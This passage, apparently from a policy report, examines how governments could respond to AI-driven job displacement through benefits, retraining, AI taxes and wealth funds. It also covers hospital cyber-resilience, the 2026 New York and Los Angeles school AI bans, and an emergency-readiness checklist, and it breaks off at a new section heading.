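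Even in the extreme scenario, the country could afford to compensate the losers. Total income from work would be about the same as without AI, and owners of capital would receive the whole gain. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare. But governments shouldn't assume that growth will always be large enough to compensate workers easily. Korinek and colleagues also ran a case in which AI advanced and spread only as far as in the substantial scenario and investment responded weakly, but with three assumptions from the extreme scenario: AI does 90% of its work without people, it creates no new tasks for them, and changing occupation is very hard. GDP rose by only 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the gain.

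### Anthropic's three tiers

In June, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* that ties policy measures to the US unemployment rate. It is the most detailed plan of this kind from an AI company.

| Unemployment | Measures | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American; wage insurance; easier entry to licensed occupations; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff; training grants; better job matching | The accounts themselves, because they need years to grow |
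| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job; limits on the pace of displacement | Benefit systems that can handle a surge in claims |
| Above historical peaks | Income support that lasts as long as the crisis; new taxes; possibly a basic income, public wealth funds or shares for workers; more paid work in care, teaching and the community | Ways to collect the new taxes and pay almost everyone |

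In any scenario, governments should start with better statistics, including compulsory reports from AI companies and firms that use AI; a small unit to interpret them; and modern systems for paying benefits. Many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency benefit extensions during the pandemic.

Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human work. A tax credit for keeping staff makes sense in a temporary shock, but in a lasting fall it would tie people's incomes to disappearing jobs. Anthropic therefore expects to phase out some early measures if unemployment reaches the third tier, where benefits would gradually move from a share of each person's previous wage to a common minimum.

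At the second tier, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that slow firms' adoption of AI to manage the pace of displacement. These would have to apply to every firm, since a firm that slows down alone loses business to the rest. Waiting for 10% unemployment is probably too late, because slowing adoption helps most before the queue for new jobs gets long. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is at 11.9% when more than a fifth of cognitive jobs have gone, so most of those losses would have happened by the time the limits began.

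The tiers also don't match the scenarios exactly. The modest and substantial scenarios both stay in the first tier. Unemployment of 11.9% would be higher than any annual average in the US since the Second World War, but less than half the peak of the 1930s. It therefore isn't clear whether the second tier's measures or the third's would apply. A law based on this framework would need an exact threshold for the last tier.

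### OpenAI's ideas and Gates's proposals

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposes taxes on automated labour, pilots of a 32-hour week and a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to pay for, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* adds health care and pensions that workers keep when they change jobs. It also proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes set thresholds.

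This last idea resembles Anthropic's tiers, but the list leaves the thresholds for others to define. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls the ideas "early and exploratory". A government would have to decide most of the difficult details itself before putting them into effect.

Bill Gates wants to tax AI tokens and robots and to set aside some work as "Human Reserved". In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he says this status would be permanent for work that people want a human to do, such as childcare or jury service, and temporary for jobs held by workers who can't realistically change careers, such as factory workers close to retirement. In professions like teaching and medicine, people would keep their jobs but use AI to do more.

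Gates could imagine reserving at most 40% of jobs for humans, and only in "a very extreme form" of the idea. Occupations that Korinek and colleagues don't class as cognitive already make up almost 38% of employment. Reserving those would save very few jobs from AI before robots improve, so a government that wanted to help soon would have to reserve office work. That is also the work where software is hardest to detect and foreign competitors can most easily use it.

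Occupational licences are the closest existing equivalent to reserved jobs, because they also restrict work to certain people. Anthropic cites research showing that licensing in the US reduces employment and raises prices without enough benefit to compensate. Reserved jobs would probably raise prices too, although they would exclude machines instead of people. Temporary reservations are easier to defend because they have an end date and cover the people least likely to benefit from retraining.

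Critics dispute both the warnings of AI job loss and the proposed remedies. *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (University of Maryland's Smith School, 2026) reports that Gupta, a business professor, sees no disruption in hiring data and would prefer a four-day week if displacement grows. Moving everyone from five days to four would require employers to hire one extra worker for every four they have, but only if staff did no more work per hour. Firms in four-day-week trials often report getting as much done as before, which is good for their staff but creates no new jobs.

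### Who is making the proposals

Anthropic and OpenAI earn more when firms use more AI, including when it replaces staff. Some of their proposals would also help their own businesses. OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as essential infrastructure and to expand the electricity grid. Anthropic wants the investment accounts to be allowed to hold shares in AI companies, which would let the public share in the gains but also create demand for those shares. Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020 and says the profits from his technology investments go to his foundation, according to Gizmodo's *Bill Gates warns humanity about AI*.

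OpenAI has faced the sharpest criticism. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that such large changes need hard political work and won't simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of the proposals but pointed out that OpenAI's president is the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the politician who wrote New York's AI safety law.

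The criticism of the company's sincerity is fair, but it doesn't show that wage insurance or a wealth fund is a bad idea. It does mean that these measures shouldn't be a reason to drop rules on dangerous models, since paying displaced workers doesn't prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic accepts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response. It has also promised $350 million for research and fellowships, which is useful for testing policies but is a tiny fraction of what any of them would cost.

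### Unemployment benefits and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost pay while they look for a job. It already exists, so a legislature can extend it within weeks if the computer systems used to run it can handle the changes.

The usual objection to longer unemployment benefits is that they discourage people from looking for work. The best US evidence comes from states that extended benefits by mistake. States can pay benefits for longer when their unemployment rate is high, but early estimates of the rate are often wrong. In a 2019 study, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis compared these states with others and concluded that the long extensions after the 2008 financial crisis had raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Households cut their spending sharply when benefits run out, so extensions support shops and other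 local businesses.

Unemployment benefits do little for someone who has never had a job, because eligibility depends on past earnings. Anthropic's proposed payments to people who can't find a first job would cover these people, which matters if AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners.

Wage insurance helps people who can find a new job only at lower pay. Suppose a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 takes a job that pays $45,000. A scheme that covers half the difference would pay her $7,500 a year. The American scheme of 2009, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid workers over 50 up to $10,000 in total. Under that cap, her payments would last 16 months. A government would probably need a year or more to set up a general scheme, because officials have to check both the old wage and the new one.

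In the United States, Benjamin Hyman and two colleagues found that workers who qualified for the scheme spent less time out of work, and that it paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less favourable. The scheme also depends on jobs being available, so in the extreme scenario it would help a manager who becomes a builder's assistant but not one who finds no work.

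### Retraining

Retraining is meant to help people whose skills have lost value. Existing programmes can enrol people within months, but developing new courses and training new teachers takes years, which limits how many people retraining can help adjust.

Trade Adjustment Assistance offers the best long-term evidence. Officials varied in how strictly they judged applications, so Hyman could compare similar workers who were approved or rejected largely by chance. In a 2018 study of 300,000 workers, he found that those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The programme worked well for those it reached, but it reached few. According to Equitable Growth, officials certified only about 280,000 workers even in 2010, its peak year since 1980. Equitable Growth recommends simpler approval, faster help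 and funding on the scale of the disruption.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses federal training records from 2012 to 2024 to compare people who trained with similar people who received only job-search help. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moving into work less exposed to AI.

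An earlier version of the paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. It also found that the gains came mainly from the years when staff shortages were worst. If AI displaced millions of people, employers would have plenty of applicants, and the same courses might be worth much less than $3,000 a quarter.

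*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is more pessimistic. It covers over 23 million records from the same federal programme and concludes that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and some of their wage gains may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. The two results are partly compatible, because this study measures how routine a job is, not how much of it AI can do. An office worker who becomes a care assistant has moved to a job less exposed to AI, but the work may still be routine.

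Short courses designed with particular employers have done better, raising participants' earnings by 12% to 34% in randomised trials reviewed by Lawrence Katz and colleagues. But those programmes screened applicants and mostly served low-paid workers, so they may help a 50-year-old accountant less. A government should expand these courses first and pay for general retraining only where local employers are hiring.

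### Taxes on AI use

A tax on AI could slow the replacement of workers and raise money to support them. One reason to slow it would be to correct for the demand lost when workers are replaced. Gates emphasises that employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot as an expense immediately. Wages are also deductible, so most of robots' tax advantage comes from the payroll tax. Cutting that tax would reduce the advantage without anyone having to measure AI use in tokens, but it would also reduce government revenue when the government might need more.

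Oren Etzioni's GeekWire column *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* agrees with Gates that the safety net depends on taxes on the wages that AI erodes. In the extreme scenario, total wages in 2030 are about the same as without AI, so payroll tax revenue wouldn't collapse. But three times as many people would be out of work, and nearly all the extra income would go to owners of capital. Compensating cognitive workers would take 9% of GDP, or about 16% of all capital income. Owners could pay a tax that large and still be much better off than without AI.

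Whether to tax AI depends on how far it has advanced. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models a government that wants to redistribute income between cognitive and manual workers without discouraging either group from working. While cognitive workers have the advantage, AI narrows the gap, so the best policy is to subsidise it. Once AI has lowered cognitive pay enough that cognitive workers consider manual jobs, more AI widens the gap in the other direction, and the best policy is to tax it. A basic income doesn't change this result.

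Pay for manual and other non-cognitive work rises relative to cognitive pay by about 6% in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario and by 51% in their extreme scenario. The larger rise could plausibly pass the turning point, but the smaller one may not. Growiec and colleagues' model has no unemployment or foreign competitors, so it can't provide a precise date for a tax, but it is a good reason not to start with a high tax.

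In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a tax on tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. A government could pass such a tax within a year but would need longer to define a token and stop firms from buying AI abroad. No country has had a broad tax on AI use for long enough to provide real evidence of its effects.

### Wealth funds and basic income

If more income goes to capital, people who own no capital fall behind even when they keep their jobs. A public wealth fund gives them a share of the capital.

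Funds take years to start paying people. Alaska created one from its oil revenue in 1976 and paid its first yearly dividend in 1982. Individual accounts take even longer to grow large enough to help. A government deposit of $1,000 that earns 6.5% a year would grow to about $1,290 after four years and $3,100 after eighteen. Anthropic accepts that its accounts would do nothing for people who lose their jobs soon. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $25,000 per person to pay everyone $1,000 a year, or about $8.5 trillion for the whole US.

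Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, though it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. This is evidence against the common worry that cash payments lead people to stop working. But the dividend is usually only one or two thousand dollars a year, so the finding doesn't show what people would do with an income they could live on.

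A basic income is best suited to a lasting fall in demand for labour, because it doesn't require people to look for jobs that no longer exist. Payments can start quickly. During the pandemic, the US government sent out its first cheques within weeks of passing the law that authorised them. Finding permanent funding takes much longer.

The largest recent American trial, which Sam Altman and OpenAI helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month. The reduction was small, but the trial took place in a normal economy where anyone could still look for work. The trial also couldn't test how a universal payment would affect prices and wages, or whether voters would keep funding it.

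Paying $1,000 a month to all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. That is 9.5% of GDP in the modest scenario and 7.3% in the extreme one, so a basic income would take a smaller share of GDP in the scenario where people need it more. But it is badly targeted. An electrician whose pay had risen by a third would get the same amount as an analyst who had lost everything, unless taxes took the money back. In the first years of a disruption, longer unemployment benefits would protect displaced workers better and cost much less.

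### What the unemployment rate misses

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as its main trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. But the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it is unreliable in three situations.

First, people who lose their jobs may stop looking for work. Suppose that 960 out of 1,000 people in the labour force have jobs and 40 are unemployed, a rate of 4%. Then 60 people lose their jobs. If they all look for work, the rate rises to 10% and the second tier begins. If 40 of them give up, the rate is 60/960, or 6.3%. If all 60 give up, it is 40/940, or 4.3%, and the trigger isn't met even though 60 jobs have been lost. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to reduce participation, so the trigger is likely to fail in this way.

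Second, the losses may be confined to beginners. The shortfall in young Americans' employment in exposed occupations is less than 0.6% of total headcount. Even if all the missing workers counted as unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.6 points. A trigger at 10% could never detect this problem, and one at 5% might not either.

Third, pay may fall instead of employment. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with wages that adjust immediately. Unemployment was only 3.1%, lower than in an economy without AI, while pay for cognitive work was 42% lower, so someone looking only at the unemployment rate would mistake this for a boom.

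### A trigger with three measures

A government could cover these gaps by using a different measure for each kind of help:

- **Longer benefits and more training places** start in a region when the share of people aged 25 to 54 who are in work falls at least one percentage point below its level two years earlier. This counts people who have stopped looking.
- **Subsidies for taking on trainees** start when young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations falls at least 10% behind their employment elsewhere.
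- **Taxes or limits on automation** start when pay in exposed occupations falls at least 10% relative to other pay, compared with 2026.

These thresholds are only examples, but the scenarios make it possible to test two of them against a 10% unemployment rate:

| Case | Unemployment reaches 10% | Share in work falls by a point | Relative pay falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | No | No | No (−0.7%) |
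| Substantial scenario | No | No | No (−5.9%) |
| Extreme scenario | Yes, but late | Yes | Yes (−34%) |
| Extreme scenario, flexible wages | No | No | Yes (−66%) |
| 60 of 1,000 workers lose their jobs and give up | No | Yes | Depends on pay |

The trainee measure has already passed its threshold, with the gap at 19% in June 2026. Because the cause of the gap is disputed, a government should use this measure to trigger only inexpensive help.

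The pay measure can mislead, because average pay in an occupation rises if firms stop hiring low-paid beginners, even when nobody has had a raise. To correct for this, statisticians would have to follow the same workers over time, and at present they often can't. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* points out that the wage records American states collect generally leave out job titles and hours worked. Adding them would cost little compared with any of the measures the data would trigger, and it should happen now.

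### False alarms and late alarms

A sensitive trigger will sometimes start a measure that nobody needs, while a cautious one will start a needed measure too late. In the US recession that followed the housing crash and began in December 2007, a trigger set at 10% unemployment would not have been met until October 2009, four months after the recession had officially ended. A trigger set at a one-point fall in the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work would have been met before the end of 2008.

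The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster signal in 2019 to trigger automatic payments. It goes off when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. It would have gone off in early 2008, but it also did so in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. It could also miss job losses from AI, because unemployment in the substantial scenario rises by only 0.8 points over several years, which may be too gradual to set it off.

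How sensitive a trigger should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the problem is real when the alarm sounds, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and D the cost of waiting for more evidence when the problem is real. Acting is better if

p × D > (1 − p) × F,

which means that p must be higher than F/(F + D).

Suppose waiting to act on a real problem would cost displaced workers $10 billion. If extending benefits by mistake would waste $2 billion, the government should extend them once the chance of a real problem exceeds one in six. If limiting automation by mistake would lose $30 billion of output, it should wait until the chance exceeds three in four. The experience of states that extended benefits because of faulty data suggests that such false alarms do little harm. The government should therefore set a sensitive trigger for extending benefits and a much stricter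 one for limiting automation.

A government can pay benefits without knowing whether AI caused the job losses. US unemployment reached 10% in 1982, 2009 and 2020 for reasons other than AI, and the people who lost their jobs needed money just as much as people displaced by AI would. Before it taxes or limits automation, a government should also check that the losses are concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, since neither measure would help builders who lost their jobs in a housing crash.

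The law also needs a rule for ending each measure. Benefits should continue until the share of people in work has recovered, not just until unemployment falls, because unemployment also falls when people give up looking for work. If that share is still low after, say, three years, the drop in employment may be permanent, and the legislature should have to vote on whether to replace temporary benefits with lasting income support.

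## Preparing public institutions to absorb shocks

Income support depends on the offices that deliver it. If a benefits agency's computers fail, payments can stop even if the law is well designed. Hospitals, schools and courts also have to keep working while AI changes their work and makes some attacks on them easier. These institutions can't prepare for everything at once, so planners first have to decide which preparations can wait.

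### Problems that cannot wait

Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans think nearly everything can wait. They argue that no other preparation would matter if such a system turned against people, and that a system that did what people wanted could solve the remaining problems itself.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts part of this argument. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, for example, there is limited value in searching for new drugs by hand today. But the argument fails if a problem arrives before the AI that could help with it. A small group might use a moderately capable system to seize control of a country, and a better system couldn't undo this later because the group would control that system too.

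The argument also fails if the chance to act disappears early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons this can happen. Early rules set precedents, and the last major space treaty has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Building institutions and training staff takes years, even with excellent advice. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, but once one country has won, it has no reason to share.

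A government could apply this test to three problems:

- **Defending hospitals against AI-assisted attacks** can't wait, because the adaptation buffer may last only a few months.
- **Limiting who can command an automated police force** can't wait either, even if the force is years away. Almost everyone would agree today that no small group should control it, but people who later expect to control it will resist any limits.
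- **Searching for new drugs** can mostly wait. Expanding clinical trials can't, because hospitals need years to train staff and recruit patients.

The drug example shows that it is better to apply the test to separate tasks than to a whole problem.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not compress decades of research into a few years at some point this century, perhaps starting within a decade. They add that much of the preparation costs little if this never happens. Writing a trigger into law fits that description better than training thousands of staff, which costs more.

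Lizka Vaintrob raised a different objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. People often prepare for advanced AI as if it will arrive in a world much like today's, but earlier AI may already have changed that world enough to make most of their preparation close to worthless. For instance, a government might write an emergency law in 2026 and later find that the ministry responsible for it can no longer do the job, or that voters who once ignored AI now demand much stronger measures.

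This argument is good against detailed plans for a distant emergency, but weaker against general abilities, such as restoring patient records from a backup. A hospital needs that ability whether a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty update destroys the originals.

### Tracing an attack on a hospital network

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for finding useful measures by tracing a harm through five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact.

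Developers and regulators can intervene in the first two steps, though this gets harder as capable models become cheaper to build. The rest of society can intervene later in three ways. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

Suppose a criminal gang uses AI to write convincing emails to hospital staff, steals a password and locks the patient records until the hospital pays. The emails are the dangerous use and the locked records are the initial harm. The impact is cancelled operations, delayed treatment and possibly deaths.

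To avoid the attack, the hospital could keep staff contact details off its website, and governments could cooperate to prosecute such gangs. To defend against it, the hospital could require a second proof of identity as well as a password, and give only a few people access to the most sensitive systems. To remedy the damage, it could keep an offline copy of its records and practice restoring them.

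These measures work best together. Let a be the number of attempted attacks a year, p the share that succeed and d the days of disrupted care that each success causes. The expected disruption per year is

a × p × d.

A hospital network that faces 200 attempted attacks a year, with a 1% success rate and ten days of disruption per success, would expect 20 days of disrupted care a year. If AI lets criminals make five times as many attempts, that rises to 100 days. Halving any one of the three numbers would reduce the total to 50 days, and halving all three would reduce it to 12.5, which is less than before AI.

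This calculation assumes that the measures don't fail together. If the hospital keeps its backup copy on the same network, a gang that breaks in can lock the copy too. The disruption then lasts the full ten days each time, and the yearly total is 25 days.

### Measuring whether an institution can cope

A list of measures doesn't show whether a hospital can carry them out. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring three characteristics of a country, and they think the method could also work for a region or a sector. The table adapts their ideas on cyberattacks to the hospital network.

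| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible measures for a hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make it more susceptible to harm | Share of care that stops without computers; number and severity of past attacks |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | Time taken to install urgent software repairs; security staff on duty at night; hours needed to restore records |
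| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce future harm | Number of security trainees; share of new equipment that meets a security standard |

The two methods can reveal different weaknesses. Bernardi and colleagues' steps would show whether the network had an offline copy of its records, while measuring coping capacity could show that nobody on the night shift knew how to restore that copy.

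Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia using public data. They found several areas for improvement, including medical stockpiles and cybersecurity in government agencies. But they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough" and they had no scores from other countries to compare. Some of the proposed measures are also very indirect. One uses the number of people on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to estimate how many security professionals a country has. That might help compare countries, but a timed test of restoring records would be much more useful for judging a hospital.

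A hospital's resilience also depends on its suppliers. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. For example, a company adds to its customers' coping capacity if it gives them tools that quickly detect when an agent has failed. Simons and colleagues tested the idea on Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of what the company promises than of how well its products work.

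They also warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword that shifts responsibility onto the people who have to live with a technology. This is a fair concern. A hospital should keep backups, but it shouldn't bear all the losses from a flaw that a software company could have fixed.

### How little anyone has tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups resilience measures by whether they help society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. For example, two-factor authentication helps a hospital resist a cyberattack. Dividing its network into separate sections helps it absorb an attack by letting unaffected wards keep working. Offline backups speed up recovery, and reporting the incident helps other hospitals adapt.

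They describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-made images and text are at an early stage. Most of the examples come from dangers that didn't involve AI, and there is little concrete evidence of how well the measures work against dangers that do involve it. This lack of evidence matters more for lessons in recognising fake videos, because the fakes keep improving, than for backups, which work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the attack software.

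Money is part of the reason, since much of the benefit of resilience goes to people who don't pay for it, as with other defences. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in total for research on protecting society's systems, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, far more than the Institute offered, but that pledge also covers other causes.

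Testing one institution at a time can also miss problems that start in the services it depends on. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital that has repaired its own computers still can't treat patients normally if the laboratory that tests their blood is offline, so a realistic drill has to include the laboratory.

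### Two school bans

Schools began using AI before anyone had good evidence of how it affected learning. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the US sharply restricted pupils' use of generative AI.

New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI use by pupils from age two through eighth grade (about age 13). According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), it affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two thirds of the total. Up to 50,000 high-school pupils can join one of five supervised pilots, with 15 minutes to one class period of AI use a week. Pupils with disabilities can still use assistive technology, and teachers can use AI to plan lessons.

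Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on school laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 pupils of all ages. According to K-12 Dive, pupils aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a course on responsible use. The district acted before it received advice from the committee that school board members had set up to recommend an AI policy. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the members were surprised to hear of the block at the committee's first meeting.

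The Los Angeles and New York school districts had changed course on AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York soon followed, but by August 2023 both were moving towards allowing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

The new bans will also be hard to enforce. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) points out that companies are adding AI to many of the tools schools already use. Los Angeles cannot stop pupils from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they sign in with a school account. In a 2025 RAND survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of middle- and high-school pupils had used AI for school.

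### What the research on schools found

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, justified the moratorium by saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI helped elementary- or middle-school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, transcript, 2026).

The evidence on AI in education is thin. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published an updated review based on 1,686 papers, of which only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 had a design that could in principle show causation, and 32 met the team's standard. Five of the new studies of pupils took place in American schools, whereas the previous review had found none.

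AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it does the work for them, though neither use consistently improves learning. One study found that after ChatGPT's release, students on an online maths platform began spending less time on text practice problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on the text problems, relative to the graph problems, in supervised tests. In another study, American high-school pupils who used an interactive AI tool did better than those with a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. Researchers still don't know whether any gains last.

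Mamdani was therefore right to doubt the benefits for younger children. But weak evidence of benefit isn't evidence of harm, and it justifies a trial with some pupils at least as well as a ban for all. The case for a ban is strongest for the youngest, who are still learning to read and get along with others. Even for them, someone should spend the year studying how AI affects their learning and behavior.

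### What a planned introduction would have required

A planned introduction would have started with a fair comparison. Districts could have asked for volunteer classes, drawn lots to decide which got an AI tool first, and then tested all the pupils without AI at the end of the year and again a year later.

Such a trial has to be large because the effects of most teaching methods are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary), it needs about

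16 / δ²

pupils in each group. For a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation, that is 1,600. But pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to have similar results, so each additional classmate provides less new information. The number therefore has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between classes. With 25 pupils in a class and ρ at 0.15, the trial needs about 7,400 pupils, or 295 classes, in each group. New York's five pilots have room for an average of 10,000 pupils each, so they could be large enough.

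Some of this evidence could have been ready in time. New York dropped its first ban in May 2023. A trial that began that September could have produced its first results in summer 2024 and follow-up results in summer 2025, a year before the new moratorium. The software would have been out of date by then, but comparing pupils who asked AI for explanations with pupils who asked it for answers would still have been useful, because people can use newer models in both ways.

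Other evidence could not have existed by September 2026. A child who was six when the trial began would have been only nine, too young for anyone to know how AI had affected her education as a whole. On questions like this, a district has to take small steps it can reverse.

New York is not yet making good use of its year. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* describes a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots that officials are still developing. Schools apply for the pilots, and officials consider each application separately. Those that apply may have more enthusiastic teachers, which would make the tools look better than they are. Drawing lots among suitable applicants would solve this at little cost. The city's software checks cover privacy and security, but not yet whether a tool helps pupils learn.

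An advisory group is due to make its recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. A few months of using a tool for 15 minutes a week may have no measurable effect, and officials shouldn't take that as proof that AI makes no difference. Los Angeles blocked access for every pupil at once, so it has nobody to compare them with. It could still run a fair test by restoring access first in schools chosen at random.

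### Preparing for emergencies

A hospital under attack may have only minutes to respond, far less than the year a school district can spend studying a problem. Two earlier attacks on health services show what can go wrong, though neither involved today's AI.

In March 2021 someone at Ireland's national health service opened a malicious email attachment. Antivirus software on that computer detected the attackers' tools within two weeks, but it was set to report them, not block them, and nobody acted on the warning in time. In May the attackers locked systems across the country. Recovery took about four months, even though the attackers released the key within a week, according to a review by the consulting firm PwC.

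Failures of AI itself can be harder to detect than attacks. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI often contributes to harm indirectly. If a system wrongly marks some patients as non-urgent, for example, the only sign may be a gradual rise in late diagnoses. A hospital therefore needs doctors to recheck a random sample of the system's decisions and one person to receive every report of a suspected error.

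The WannaCry cyberattack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts in May 2017. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan but hadn't tested it locally. Because nobody had rehearsed for a national cyberattack, it wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response. Some staff lost their email and had to rely on telephones and WhatsApp.

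The person on duty at night should have the authority to disconnect the network without waiting for a director, because hesitation could disrupt care for months, while a false alarm might disrupt it for a few hours. But disconnecting cuts doctors off from test results and prescriptions, so it is safe only if staff have practised working on paper.

Rehearsals should also cover the period after the computers are working again. Suppose an emergency reduces a hospital's work by a share s for t days, and afterwards the hospital can do a share r more than its normal work. Clearing the backlog takes

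t × s / r

days. Ten days at half capacity followed by 10% extra work would mean 50 days of catching up. A hospital that is already full has almost nothing to spare, so it needs an agreement with its neighbours, made in advance, to take some of its patients.

A benefits agency could practise repeating last month's payments when its system fails and correcting mistakes later. This would help people who already receive benefits but not those who have just lost their jobs, so the agency would also need a simple emergency payment for new claimants. Offices that rely on an AI model should also practise working without it.

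### A checklist for outsiders

An auditor, journalist or patients' group can learn a good deal about an institution's readiness by asking for records of what it has done. A written plan is weak evidence of readiness, as the English case shows.

1. **What stops if the computers or the AI supplier fail?** The institution should have a list of its essential services and how long people can safely go without each one.
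2. **How would it deal with its most likely threats?** For each threat, it should have ways to avoid the harm, defend against it and remedy it. The remedy should still work if the defence fails.
3. **When did it last restore its records from an offline copy?** Ask how long this took and whether it covered all the essential systems. An institution that has never done this isn't ready, however good its other answers are.
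4. **Who noticed the last few serious problems?** If it was usually patients, parents or claimants, the institution's own monitoring is weak.
5. **Who can disconnect a system at three in the morning?** Ask for the name of the person on duty, and check that they know they have this authority.
6. **When did staff last work without AI or computers?** The rehearsal should have included night staff and important suppliers.
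7. **How would it clear a backlog?** Look for spare capacity or a signed agreement with another institution.
8. **How does it know whether its AI tools work?** It should be comparing results with and without them, and should have decided in advance what result would make it stop.
9. **What did it fix after the last rehearsal?** Ask for a list of the faults and the dates of the repairs. If the rehearsal found no faults, it was probably too easy.

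## Assigning authority among companies, governments and states

A hospital can authorize one person to disconnect its network at any hour, but nobody has comparable authority over how fast AI develops or spreads. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

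### Why a plan needs an enforcer

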